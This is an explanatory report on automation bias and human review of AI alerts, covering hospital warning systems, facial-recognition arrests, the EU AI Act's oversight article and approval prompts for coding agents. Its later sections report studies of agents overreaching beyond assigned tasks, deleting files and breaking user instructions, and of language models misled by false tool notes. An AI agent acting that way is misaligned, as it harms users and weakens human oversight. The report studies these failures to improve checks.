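|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| AI scores shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| AI scores withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the scores recovered some of the lost accuracy, and the remaining gap compared with working without AI was not statistically significant. Unneeded treatments returned to about the same level as without AI, but clinicians still failed to give 42% of needed treatments, compared with 31% without AI.

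The increase in false negatives is relative to having no AI. Withholding the scores rather than showing them made almost no difference to missed treatments (42% against 41%). The comparison with no AI is less reliable, because every clinician did the cases without AI first and may have been less careful by the later ones. On this evidence, a hospital choosing only between showing and hiding doubtful scores would still do better to hide them.

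Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took a withheld score as the absence of a diagnosis, even though they had ticked a box confirming that it did not mean the AI had ruled the condition out. The conditions with visible scores may also have come to mind more easily, drawing attention away from the others.

More generally, people learn to relax when a good detector raises no alert, because a problem really is less likely then. But a nurse looking at a quiet screen cannot tell whether the system found nothing or a filter removed the alert. Most suppressed alerts leave no trace, so the effect could be stronger than in the experiment, where clinicians at least saw a message.

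Experience with decision-support tools may limit the rise in missed treatments, which was 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice and 2 points among those who had. However, the researchers did not test this difference for significance, and the experienced group was older and included more physicians.

A real system would probably do worse than the one in the experiment, because the researchers knew the correct diagnoses and could withhold every wrong score, while a working system can only estimate which of its scores are wrong. The researchers also note that failing to treat this condition may do more harm than treating it unnecessarily, so a hospital should measure both kinds of error before it adopts selective prediction.

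### Language models that screen alerts

A language model can read the evidence behind each alert and dismiss the false ones, as the sepsis filter in San Diego does with clinical notes. This can greatly reduce human review, but it also hides any true alert that the model wrongly dismisses. The model often relies on other tools for its evidence, and their errors can cause it to misjudge alerts.

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, had 11 configurations of language models decide whether each function in a set of computer code contained a security flaw, using notes from an analysis tool. Some of the notes were wrong, either false assurances that a missing safety check was present or false alarms that an existing check was missing.

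Compared with true notes about the same operations, false assurances reduced the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy. For one model, deepseek-chat, they raised accuracy from 67% to 79%, apparently because the model looked for the check and found it. That model disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances.

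When Liu and Gao asked the model to verify each claim separately, it refuted 76% of false assurances and 79% of false alarms. It could therefore have caught most of the errors it missed in the original task, but it mostly hadn't checked the claims. Liu and Gao liken this to the commission errors people make when they rely on a machine's output instead of checking for themselves.

The pattern varied between models. One flagged most functions as flawed, and neither kind of false note changed its answers much. The experiment used isolated pieces of C and C++ code, but a model that screens security alerts could make the same mistake if a record wrongly listed a login as coming from an approved device.

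Telling the model to treat assurances as claims to verify did not reliably help. When the assurances were false, this instruction at first raised accuracy from 64% to 82%. On new code, it raised accuracy only from 38% to 45%, which could be due to chance.

A separate verification step worked better. One call to the model checked each claim against the code, and a second call judged the function with the refuted claims marked as contradicted. On new code, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy when given false assurances from 54% to 66%. A second model improved from 78% to 84%, which was not statistically significant. In earlier development tests, deleting the refuted claims helped only about half as much as showing them with the contradiction. A screener should therefore probably pass on the reason a claim is wrong instead of just removing the claim.

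### Software flaws found faster than people can check them

A faster detector can shift the backlog to whoever does the next check. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which uses its AI models to look for security flaws in important software. By 2 November, according to Anthropic's public dashboard (2026), the models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 94.2% of those reviewed as real. Anthropic calls this human review the rate-limiting step.

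The next queue is at the open-source projects. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public ledger marked 217 flaws as fixed, while Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to maintainers. The ledger also contained 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings. Anthropic's dashboard gives a higher count of 629 patched flaws. Cornelißen explains that this count includes fixes by maintainers who never replied to the report. Even by that count, maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the reported flaws.

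VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the number of findings grew by 11,813 between 8 September and 2 November, while the number marked fixed grew by 15. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and is a harsh critic of Glasswing. Anthropic updates the ledger of findings only in occasional batches, so the count of fixes probably lags. Duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670 over the same period. Some of that increase may come from the backlog, because the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to report the flaw first.

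In October, Anthropic began offering open-source projects an opt-in service that sends them vulnerability reports no person has reviewed. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes the company as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". The service gets information sooner to maintainers, who know their own code best. But VentureBeat points out that many such projects rely on small teams of volunteers who are not security professionals. According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, the service is meant for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, and many others are already overwhelmed.

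The people who receive reports can judge a very different share of them to be true. Anthropic's 94.2% covers only findings that the outside firms reviewed, and it counts duplicates and real bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix. Curl's maintainers had rejected 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic because they weren't vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity, and not yet assessed the other nine.

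## Designing the check before action

A check improves on the alert only if the reviewer adds something new, such as an independent judgement or fresh evidence. Designers can require at least six steps for this purpose.

| What the reviewer has to do | Main cost | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the case before seeing the AI's answer | A full judgement of every case | The reviewer sticks to a wrong first answer |
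| Consult evidence the AI did not use | Time to get the evidence, if it exists | The new evidence depends on the alert after all |
| Write a reason | Typing for every alert | Stock phrases |
| Wait before deciding | Delay, even in urgent cases | The reviewer does something else in the meantime |
| Read an explanation | Reading time | The explanation persuades without making the answer easier to check |
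| Ask a second person | More staff time, and more misses if both must agree | The second person follows the first |

### Judging before seeing the answer

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick judgement and makes a person think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and "diagnostic time-outs". Designers of AI tools have since used it to counter automation bias.

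In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three such steps on 199 online participants. The participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI that was right three-quarters of the time offered suggestions. Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to choose an ingredient before seeing the suggestion, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

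| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forced to think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, people who were forced to think first answered correctly more than three times as often as people who were not, but they recovered less than half of the accuracy lost by using the AI. Over all the questions together, thinking first made no detectable difference to accuracy. The figures imply that it made people slightly less accurate when the AI was right (about 67% correct instead of 72%), presumably because they rejected some good suggestions.

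That trade would be better for most alert systems, which are wrong far more often. If four suggestions in five had been wrong and people had behaved the same way, forcing them to think would have raised their overall score from about 21% to 35%. The true gain would probably be smaller, because people would soon learn to distrust such an AI.

The three forcing steps did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer judging first over a short wait. When the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the designs they trusted and liked least. Complaints from staff are therefore a poor guide to whether a check works, although a check that people hate may not stay in use for long.

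Judging first can also make people reject good advice. In 2022 Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who recorded their own findings first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion.

It is harder to have reviewers judge before seeing the system's answer when they are checking alerts, because an alert already tells them that the system has found something, but a designer can still hide the details. For example, a guard could watch the original video without the software's box or "gun" label, and say what the person is holding before seeing what the software concluded. The organisation could record this first judgement and count how often seeing the software's conclusion led the guard to correct a mistake or make one.

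### Consulting evidence the AI did not use

A nurse who rereads the blood pressure and heart rate behind a sepsis alert may catch a faulty reading, but the model has already used those numbers. The nurse learns more by examining the patient or ordering a new blood test.

The earlier camera example shows how much new evidence can raise the probability that an alert is true. About 4% of those alerts were true. Suppose the guard phones the front desk, and a receptionist who can see the person would report a gun in 70% of real cases and 1% of false alarms. A report of a gun multiplies the odds by 70 and raises the probability to 76%, well above the one-in-three threshold for sending armed officers.

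The calculation fails if the alert influences the receptionist's answer. If a guard asks "Our system has spotted a man with a gun, can you see him?", the question encourages the receptionist to see a gun, while "What is the man by the lift carrying?" does not. In a hospital, one doctor might copy "possible sepsis" from an alert into a patient's notes, and the next doctor might mistake it for a colleague's own finding.

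Reviewers also need access to the evidence, as the child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County had. If the evidence would arrive too late, the organisation should plan a milder action that weaker evidence can justify.

### Giving reasons and waiting

A written reason is probably most useful when the reviewer has to argue against the alert. In a 2000 study, Thomas Mussweiler, Fritz Strack and Tim Pfeiffer mentioned a high or a low price for a used car to German car experts, then asked them to value it. The experts' valuations shifted towards the price mentioned, but less so if the researchers had also asked for arguments against that price. The check could similarly require a reviewer to answer "what else could explain this?" before accepting an alert.

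Reviewers who write many reasons tend to fall back on stock phrases, such as "will monitor", which doctors gave as a reason for overriding drug alerts. A form can discourage this by asking for an observation that someone else could check, such as an object's colour or the time of the last blood pressure reading. It should ask for the same amount of writing whether the reviewer accepts or dismisses the alert, so that neither answer is easier.

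A compulsory wait takes as long in easy cases as in hard ones. Waiting 30 seconds on each of the 209 daily alerts in the worked example would add 1.7 hours of work a day. The participants in *To Trust or to Think* could study the meal while they waited, but a busy reviewer might answer a message instead. Waiting is more useful when it produces new evidence. If the patient can safely wait ten minutes, a second blood pressure reading can show whether the first was a fluke.

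### When an explanation helps

An explanation helps when it makes the AI's answer easier to check than to work out. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) reports five experiments in which people tried to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Checking whether a highlighted path crosses a wall takes much less effort than solving a hard maze, but it saves hardly any work in an easy one.

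As this reasoning predicts, explanations reduced overreliance when the mazes were hard. When the researchers made the explanations harder to understand, people used them less and relied more on wrong answers. A larger bonus for correct answers also reduced overreliance. The researchers conclude that overreliance is partly a strategic choice about effort. However, paying for accuracy had no consistent effect in the image-labelling study by Beck and colleagues, so employers can't count on bonuses to reduce overreliance.

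People may not look for an error even when it is easy to find. In the meal experiment, the explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, and every AI error came from missing the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. Anyone who compared the list with the photograph could have noticed that the rice, say, was missing. Yet people who immediately saw the list and the suggestion found the right ingredient only 8% of the time. A designer who knows that a system tends to overlook things should ask users about omissions directly, with a question such as "Is any food in the picture missing from this list?"

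Explanations of real alerts often make the facts easy to check, but not the conclusion drawn from them. If a security alert quotes the log entry, an analyst can confirm within seconds that a login came from abroad, but still doesn't know whether the employee is on holiday. A paragraph on why foreign logins are suspicious would take longer to read and wouldn't help the analyst check where the login came from or whether the employee is away.

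### Asking a second person

Suppose two reviewers each accept 5% of false alarms and 80% of true alerts. The detector in the worked example sends them 200 false alarms and 9 true alerts a day.

| Rule for acting | False alarms accepted, out of 200 | True alerts accepted, out of 9 | Share of accepted alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer accepts | 10 | 7.2 | 42% |
| Both accept, judging independently | 0.5 | 5.8 | 92% |
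| Both accept, but the second accepts half of the false alarms that the first accepted | 5 | 5.8 | 54% |
| Either accepts, judging independently | 19.5 | 8.6 | 31% |

If the two reviewers each accept 5% of false alarms and judge independently, both will accept the same false alarm in 0.5 of the 200 cases on average. If the second reviewer instead accepts half of the false alarms that the first accepted, five get through, ten times as many. The benefit of a second reviewer therefore depends mostly on how often the two make the same mistakes.

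Requiring agreement also causes misses. If each reviewer accepts 80% of true alerts, two independent reviewers will both accept only 64% (0.8 × 0.8). The third row of the table assumes that they still judge true alerts independently, but a second reviewer who tends to follow the first on false alarms will probably do so on true alerts too, and will reject fewer of them.

The better rule depends on the action. Requiring both reviewers to agree suits an armed response, where a false action can kill someone. For a phone call, where a miss was 100 times as bad as a needless call, acting if either reviewer accepts the alert is better. That would cut the combined harm of misses and needless calls from the equivalent of 190 needless calls a day to about 56, though the second reviewer would need almost ten hours to check what the first had dismissed.

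When both reviewers must agree, the second needs to check only the 17 alerts that the first accepted, which takes less than an hour at three minutes each. But the second reviewer then knows that a colleague has already accepted them all. A supervisor could hide this by mixing in 17 dismissed alerts, which would bring the total time to under two hours.

A second reviewer should answer before hearing the first reviewer's opinion and, where possible, look at different evidence. Having two people work together is not enough. In one of Skitka's follow-up experiments, working in pairs made no detectable difference to students' errors. The organisation also needs a rule for settling disagreements. In British breast screening, two readers examine each mammogram, and a third reader or a panel usually decides when they disagree.

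### Remote nurses at Kaiser Permanente

Kaiser Permanente's hospitals in Northern California sent alerts to a remote nurse instead of directly to the wards. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes the system and its results.

Every hour, a statistical model used each ward patient's record to estimate the risk of death or an unplanned transfer to intensive care within the next 12 hours. It raised an alert if the risk reached 8%. At that threshold, it produced one new alert a day for every 35 patients and had a sensitivity of 49%. Since a risk of 8% was enough, most alerts probably concerned patients who would not have deteriorated within 12 hours.

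In a pilot at two hospitals, clinicians saw the scores on their own screens. *What Do We Do After the Pilot Is Done?* reports that Kaiser removed the scores from those screens before the wider rollout. Instead, specially trained remote nurses reviewed the chart of each flagged patient and contacted a rapid-response nurse at the hospital. That nurse did a structured assessment and called the patient's physician, who could start urgent treatment, move the patient to intensive care or arrange a palliative care consultation. The remote nurse then followed up to make sure staff had completed the steps.

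Under this arrangement, one reviewer read the chart for each alert and a second could assess the patient in person. The 12-hour warning gave them time for both reviews. Rapid-response nurses were on duty around the clock and had no regular patients, so checking an alert did not take them away from other patients' care.

Kaiser introduced the programme at 19 more hospitals between August 2016 and January 2019. Escobar and colleagues studied hospital stays in which a patient reached the alert threshold, comparing 15,487 stays after the hospital had started the programme with 28,462 before. Within 30 days of reaching the threshold, 15.8% of patients in the first group and 20.4% in the second had died. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the patients and for trends over time, the risk of death was 16% lower with the programme (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%).

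The programme may not have caused all of that difference. Kaiser chose the launch order for 16 of the 19 hospitals for practical reasons instead of at random, and each hospital's comparison patients came from before its launch. Other improvements in care over those years could have contributed if the adjustment for time trends did not fully account for them. The researchers found no consistent change in measurements or treatments that would explain the lower mortality, and they could not rule out a broad change in the hospitals' culture.

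Among patients who never reached the alert threshold, adjusted mortality was only 3% lower with the programme, a difference that could be due to chance. This is evidence against a general improvement in care. But a new emphasis on deteriorating patients could have helped those patients without the model, and it would not have affected patients below the threshold.

The study also can't show how much the remote nurses contributed, because it compared the whole programme with no programme. Escobar and colleagues cite an earlier study, by Armando Bedoya and colleagues, in which an automated warning score alerted ward staff directly. Nurses largely ignored the alerts, and neither deaths nor intensive care admissions changed. The contrast suggests the remote nurses helped, but the hospital system in the earlier study also used a simpler score. Kaiser could spread the nurses' cost over 21 hospitals,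 which many hospitals cannot do.

### Prompt confirmation of TREWS alerts

TREWS, a sepsis system developed at Johns Hopkins University, leaves the check to the clinicians treating the patient. When it raises an alert, a clinician opens a page in the electronic record and enters an evaluation. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that clinicians at five hospitals evaluated 89% of 31,591 alerts, including 53% within an hour and 73% within three hours. The system's sensitivity was 82%.

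Clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the TREWS alerts they evaluated. That is high for a sepsis system, but they judged each case after seeing the alert, so any automation bias would inflate the figure. At one hospital, the designers responded to staff feedback by making TREWS wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before raising an alert. Waiting should make alerts easier to verify, but it leaves less time to treat the patient.

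In 2022 Roy Adams, Suchi Saria and colleagues published a study of 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, patients were about 18% less likely to die in hospital, after adjustment, than when no one did.

Both groups had alerts, so the study compares prompt confirmation with late or no confirmation, not TREWS with ordinary care. Clinicians probably confirm sepsis fastest when the signs are clear and the ward is well staffed, and such patients might do better even without an alert. Sepsis that resembles another illness may be confirmed late and also be harder to treat. Prompt confirmation could therefore look more helpful than it is, or less helpful if clinicians respond fastest to the patients who look sickest. The researchers adjusted for the severity of illness shown in the records, but could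 not adjust for everything a doctor sees at the bedside.

A target for evaluating alerts promptly would be safer than a target for confirming more of them within three hours, although a manager might conclude from this result that clinicians should confirm more. Confirming an alert does not itself treat the patient, and a confirmation target could lead clinicians to click "sepsis" without examining the patient. A clinician could meet an evaluation target by dismissing a false alert.

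TREWS has spread since then. Bayesian Health, which sells it, had its software in 13 Cleveland Clinic hospitals by September 2025, when Cleveland Clinic (2025) announced an expansion across its American hospitals. The US Food and Drug Administration cleared the device on 30 April 2026 after finding it "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market (FDA, *510(k) Premarket Notification*, 2026). That finding does not establish that the alerts save lives. CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* repeats the 18% figure without explaining that it comes from an observational comparison.

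### Later randomised trials

Randomised trials have since tested other hospital warning systems. NEJM Journal Watch summarises one that covered about 60,000 admissions to 74 units. The system used machine learning to find signs of deterioration in nurses' real-time records. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% in the units with the system and 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. Such an alert may partly reflect the nurses' own earlier concern, so a nurse who checks it shouldn't count that concern again as independent confirmation.

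The SCREEN trial tested simple sepsis alerts in five Saudi hospitals between 2019 and 2021. The software alerted nurses and physicians when a patient had at least two of three signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. Wards switched from silent to visible alerts in random order. Critical Care Reviews reports that 3.2% of patients died in hospital within 90 days with visible alerts and 3.1% with silent ones. But after statistical adjustment, mortality was 15% lower with visible alerts.

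The adjustment matters so much because wards started receiving the alerts during the pandemic. In the periods with visible alerts, 11.8% of patients had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% in the other periods. The adjusted result is probably closer to the truth, but it depends on how well the statistical model accounted for two very unusual years.

SCREEN also measured harms among all ward patients, which the study of San Diego's sepsis alerts could not do. Visible alerts were associated with more cardiac arrest calls, more new kidney dialysis and more infections with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that often spreads after antibiotic treatment. The differences were small, and the pandemic may explain some of them, but they are still a reason to examine a patient before treating an alert as a diagnosis.

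Neither trial randomised the check itself. A hospital that wants to know whether a remote nurse improves on direct alerts would have to give both groups the same alerts and vary only who checks them.

### A facial-recognition match as a lead

When police search a database for a face from a security camera, the software ranks the stored photographs by how closely they resemble it. The search can return convincing lookalikes even if the culprit isn't in the database. Police policies therefore commonly treat a match as a lead that justifies investigating someone but not, on its own, arresting them. Under the New York Police Department's policy, for instance, a match alone does not establish probable cause.

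In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family for stealing watches from a shop in 2018. A facial-recognition search had matched a blurry image from the shop's security video to his old driving licence photograph. A detective then put his photograph in a lineup and showed it to a security contractor who had seen the video but not the theft. The contractor picked him out. Williams spent about 30 hours in custody, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

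The lineup added almost no independent evidence, even though it seemed to provide a second person's confirmation. The software had selected Williams because he resembled the man in the video, so anyone who compared his photograph with the same video was likely to see the resemblance too. Even a witness who had been in the shop could have mistaken him for that man, because the two looked alike. Receipts, fingerprints or phone location data would have been better evidence, because they don't depend on what someone looks like.

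In 2019, after the search that led to Williams, Detroit began requiring a second examiner and a supervisor to confirm each match. Police still arrested Porcha Woodruff for carjacking in February 2023, after another match and after the victim picked her photograph from a lineup. She was eight months pregnant, and according to her lawsuit, neither the victim's description nor the video suggested that the suspect was pregnant. Prosecutors dropped that case too. Having more examiners compare the same two faces does little to prevent an error when the two people look alike.

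Under a June 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit police may not arrest anyone based on a match alone, or on a match followed directly by a lineup. They must have independent, reliable evidence linking the person to the crime before they hold a lineup. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

A written rule does not ensure that officers check a facial recognition match before making an arrest. In January 2025 the Washington Post reported that 15 police departments in 12 states had arrested people identified by facial recognition without independent evidence against them, in most cases contrary to their own policies. A department could make the rule harder to ignore by requiring officers to name the independent evidence in every request for an arrest warrant and disclose that the case began with a match.

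### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include certain systems used in hiring, credit scoring, medicine and policing. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text.

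They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness alone is a weak safeguard, since students in Skitka's experiments still made many automation errors after learning about them.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which identifies people at a distance, typically by comparing their faces with a database. Nobody may act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. According to a recital (an explanatory passage in the Act) reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the two may come from the same organisation, and one may be the person operating the system.

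Requiring separate verification nearly provides the independence that the two-person calculation needs. But the article doesn't require the two people to use different evidence, so both could compare the same pair of photographs and make the same mistake.

The two-person rule also has a large exception for systems used in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, which applies where EU or national law considers the rule disproportionate. A false match in these areas can lead to someone's arrest or detention. Other articles of the Act forbid police to make a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on a remote identification. The Detroit cases show that "solely" is a weak limit, because a lineup based on the match would count as a further basis for the decision.

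None of these Article 14 duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, including remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the regulation took effect on 27 July 2026.

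### Ben Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 such policies and found that most rely on abilities that people have not shown. Green argues that these policies can do harm. If reviewers cannot reliably catch a system's errors, requiring them to do so offers false reassurance. It can also legitimise a flawed system, because an agency can answer every criticism by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, that person is convenient to blame, while the officials who bought the system and the company that built it escape blame.

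Supporters of oversight can reply that an imperfect check still prevents harm. The screeners in Allegheny County overrode wrong scores more often than right ones, and without them more of the errors could have affected families. The AI Act also sets separate requirements for data, accuracy and risk management, and under Article 14 oversight should address in particular the risks that persist despite them.

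This is a good argument for keeping human checks, but it only partly answers Green, because Green does not propose abolishing them. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the planned oversight works, before the public or its representatives decide whether to allow the algorithm. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee systems effectively, but sets no minimum share of errors that they must catch.

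The protection the article gives will therefore depend partly on how regulators test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes options ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight is effective. An inspector with a checklist could confirm that a face-matching system has a stop button and that its operators have attended a course on automation bias, but would need an experiment to find out whether those operators reject false matches.

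Green's objection is strongest when a system would be unacceptable without the check, as in the camera example, where the response is to send armed officers. An organisation that plans such a response relies on its reviewers to reject nearly all false alarms, so it should have evidence that they can do this before it switches the system on.

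## Approving the actions of AI agents

A coding agent writes and runs software on a person's behalf. When asked to fix a failing test, it reads and edits files and runs commands. The wrong command could delete someone's work or publish a password, so many agents ask the user for permission first.

An AI agent's permission prompt is an alert whose default answer is yes, because the user wants the work done and approving takes one keystroke. The user needs to intervene only when a rare command should be stopped. A user who approves that command without looking has dismissed a true alert and followed a machine's wrong proposal, so alert fatigue and automation bias both lead to the same mistake.

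### Approval rates for commands and plans

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to the company's August 2026 post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported a figure of 93% in March.

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click by reflex. That is likely, but most of the commands were probably harmless, so a high approval rate can't establish it, just as a high override rate can't. The rise from 93% could mean that users had become less careful or that the agent was proposing fewer bad commands.

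By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a permission prompt. Many of these rules covered every Python or Node script, and a script can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks switched off.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked software practitioners how they handle permission requests from AI agents. Of the 107 who answered these questions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 77% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, so a high overall approval rate could hide greater care with riskier requests. These answers are self-reported and probably overstate how careful people are.

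Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work, and users reject 39% of plans. Some of the gap between that figure and the 3% for commands has nothing to do with safety. A user might reject a safe plan because it uses the wrong database or leaves out a detail. It would be better to compare the shares of harmful plans and harmful commands that users stop, but Anthropic has not reported them.

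There are still good reasons to expect users to scrutinize plans more closely than commands. A plan describes the work in ordinary language, so users can compare it with what they wanted. A command such as "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt gave too little information about what the command would do. Some reports involved both.

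Users also see a plan only once per task, whereas one of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues interviewed complained of having to click something every 10 seconds. Users often want to change a plan, so reading it is usually worthwhile.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in records of real coding sessions, where developers using Claude Code interrupted it in about 4.5% of turns but objected to its finished output after about 46% of prompts. Developers evidently engage with results they can judge, although these were early adopters who had agreed to publish their sessions. An objection afterwards comes too late if the agent has already deleted something. Users may interrupt more as they gain experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises a company study in which experienced users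 approved fewer individual steps but interrupted more often during complex tasks.

Plan approval also has weaknesses. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked with an agent on everyday tasks such as booking flights. They trusted the agent when it was wrong because its plans seemed plausible, and their changes sometimes made a good plan worse. The agent used an older model, but better models may write bad plans that are even more plausible. Plans also leave out detail. The step "Remove the old test data" could turn into a command that deletes the live database, so irreversible commands still need their own check.

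An agent can also pause partway through a task for the user to check its work. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) used a model to predict where checks would save the most time. The model weighed the time each interruption takes against the time needed to redo steps after an unnoticed error. Of 48 participants, 81% preferred this to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.5% less time. The study was about saving time rather than preventing harm, but it suggests that a few well-placed checks need not slow people down.

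### Fewer prompts and clearer prompts

Reducing the number of prompts may not be enough to make people read them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task.

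| How the system decided when to ask | Prompts per person | Overreaching actions approved when asked | Overreaching actions that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| It asked about every action | 18 | 40% | 40% |
| A model let eight harmless actions through | 10 | 46% | 46% |
| Participants set their own rules in advance | 10.9 | 67% | 60% |

The model's filtering raised the share of prompts that concerned overreach from 39% to 70%, yet people were no more likely to refuse. Participants in the third group could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved most of the resulting prompts.

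Some of these approvals were reasonable. Almost everyone let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but few people would mind. Without that action, the approval rates would be 32%, 40% and 61%, which is the same pattern. Participants might have been stricter if real money or messages had been at risk.

Clearer approval prompts look more promising. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) describe a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, so the user can spot the problem only if they know how the agent made the file.

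Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
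| The same facts, linked in a statement of the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. The further gain from stating the consequence could be due to chance, since only 20 people used each kind of prompt. Stating the consequence also didn't help with violations that depended on several earlier steps, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of the last two versions. At work, where unsafe requests are much rarer than one in two, people would probably miss a larger share of them.

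Answering 100 of the clearest prompts would take about 55 minutes, compared with 27 minutes for the short ones. Few users would tolerate that, so an agent that explains its requests clearly also has to make fewer of them.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic tested how often people stop a dangerous command. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. Anthropic also ran its classifier, an automatic check that can replace most prompts, on the same commands.

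The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier stopped 937 (89%). Both stopped the same 137 commands, the classifier alone stopped 800, and the testers alone stopped 6.

| | Classifier stopped the command | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester stopped it** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

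Requiring both the testers and the classifier to approve every command would have stopped 943 dangerous ones, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers caught only 5% of the dangerous commands that the classifier missed (6 of 116), compared with 15% of those it caught. If the two had made their mistakes independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. Some commands were apparently hard for both to recognise as dangerous.

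Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The decline looks like fatigue, but it accounts for only about 36 of the 910 misses. If testers had kept up their early rate throughout, they would have stopped about 179 commands instead of 143.

Other causes must explain the rest. Testers may already have had a habit of approving prompts, not understood the command, or seen no reason to worry about a computer that wasn't theirs. Rest breaks would do little about any of these causes.

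Even the decline is uncertain. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people rather than the same people when fresh and when tired. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised the timing of the swap. If the swap came after a fixed time, for example, the testers who had already seen 50 prompts would tend to be the fastest clickers, who might have missed the command at any point. Randomly assigning the swap to an early or a late prompt would largely solve this if few testers finished before reaching the late one.

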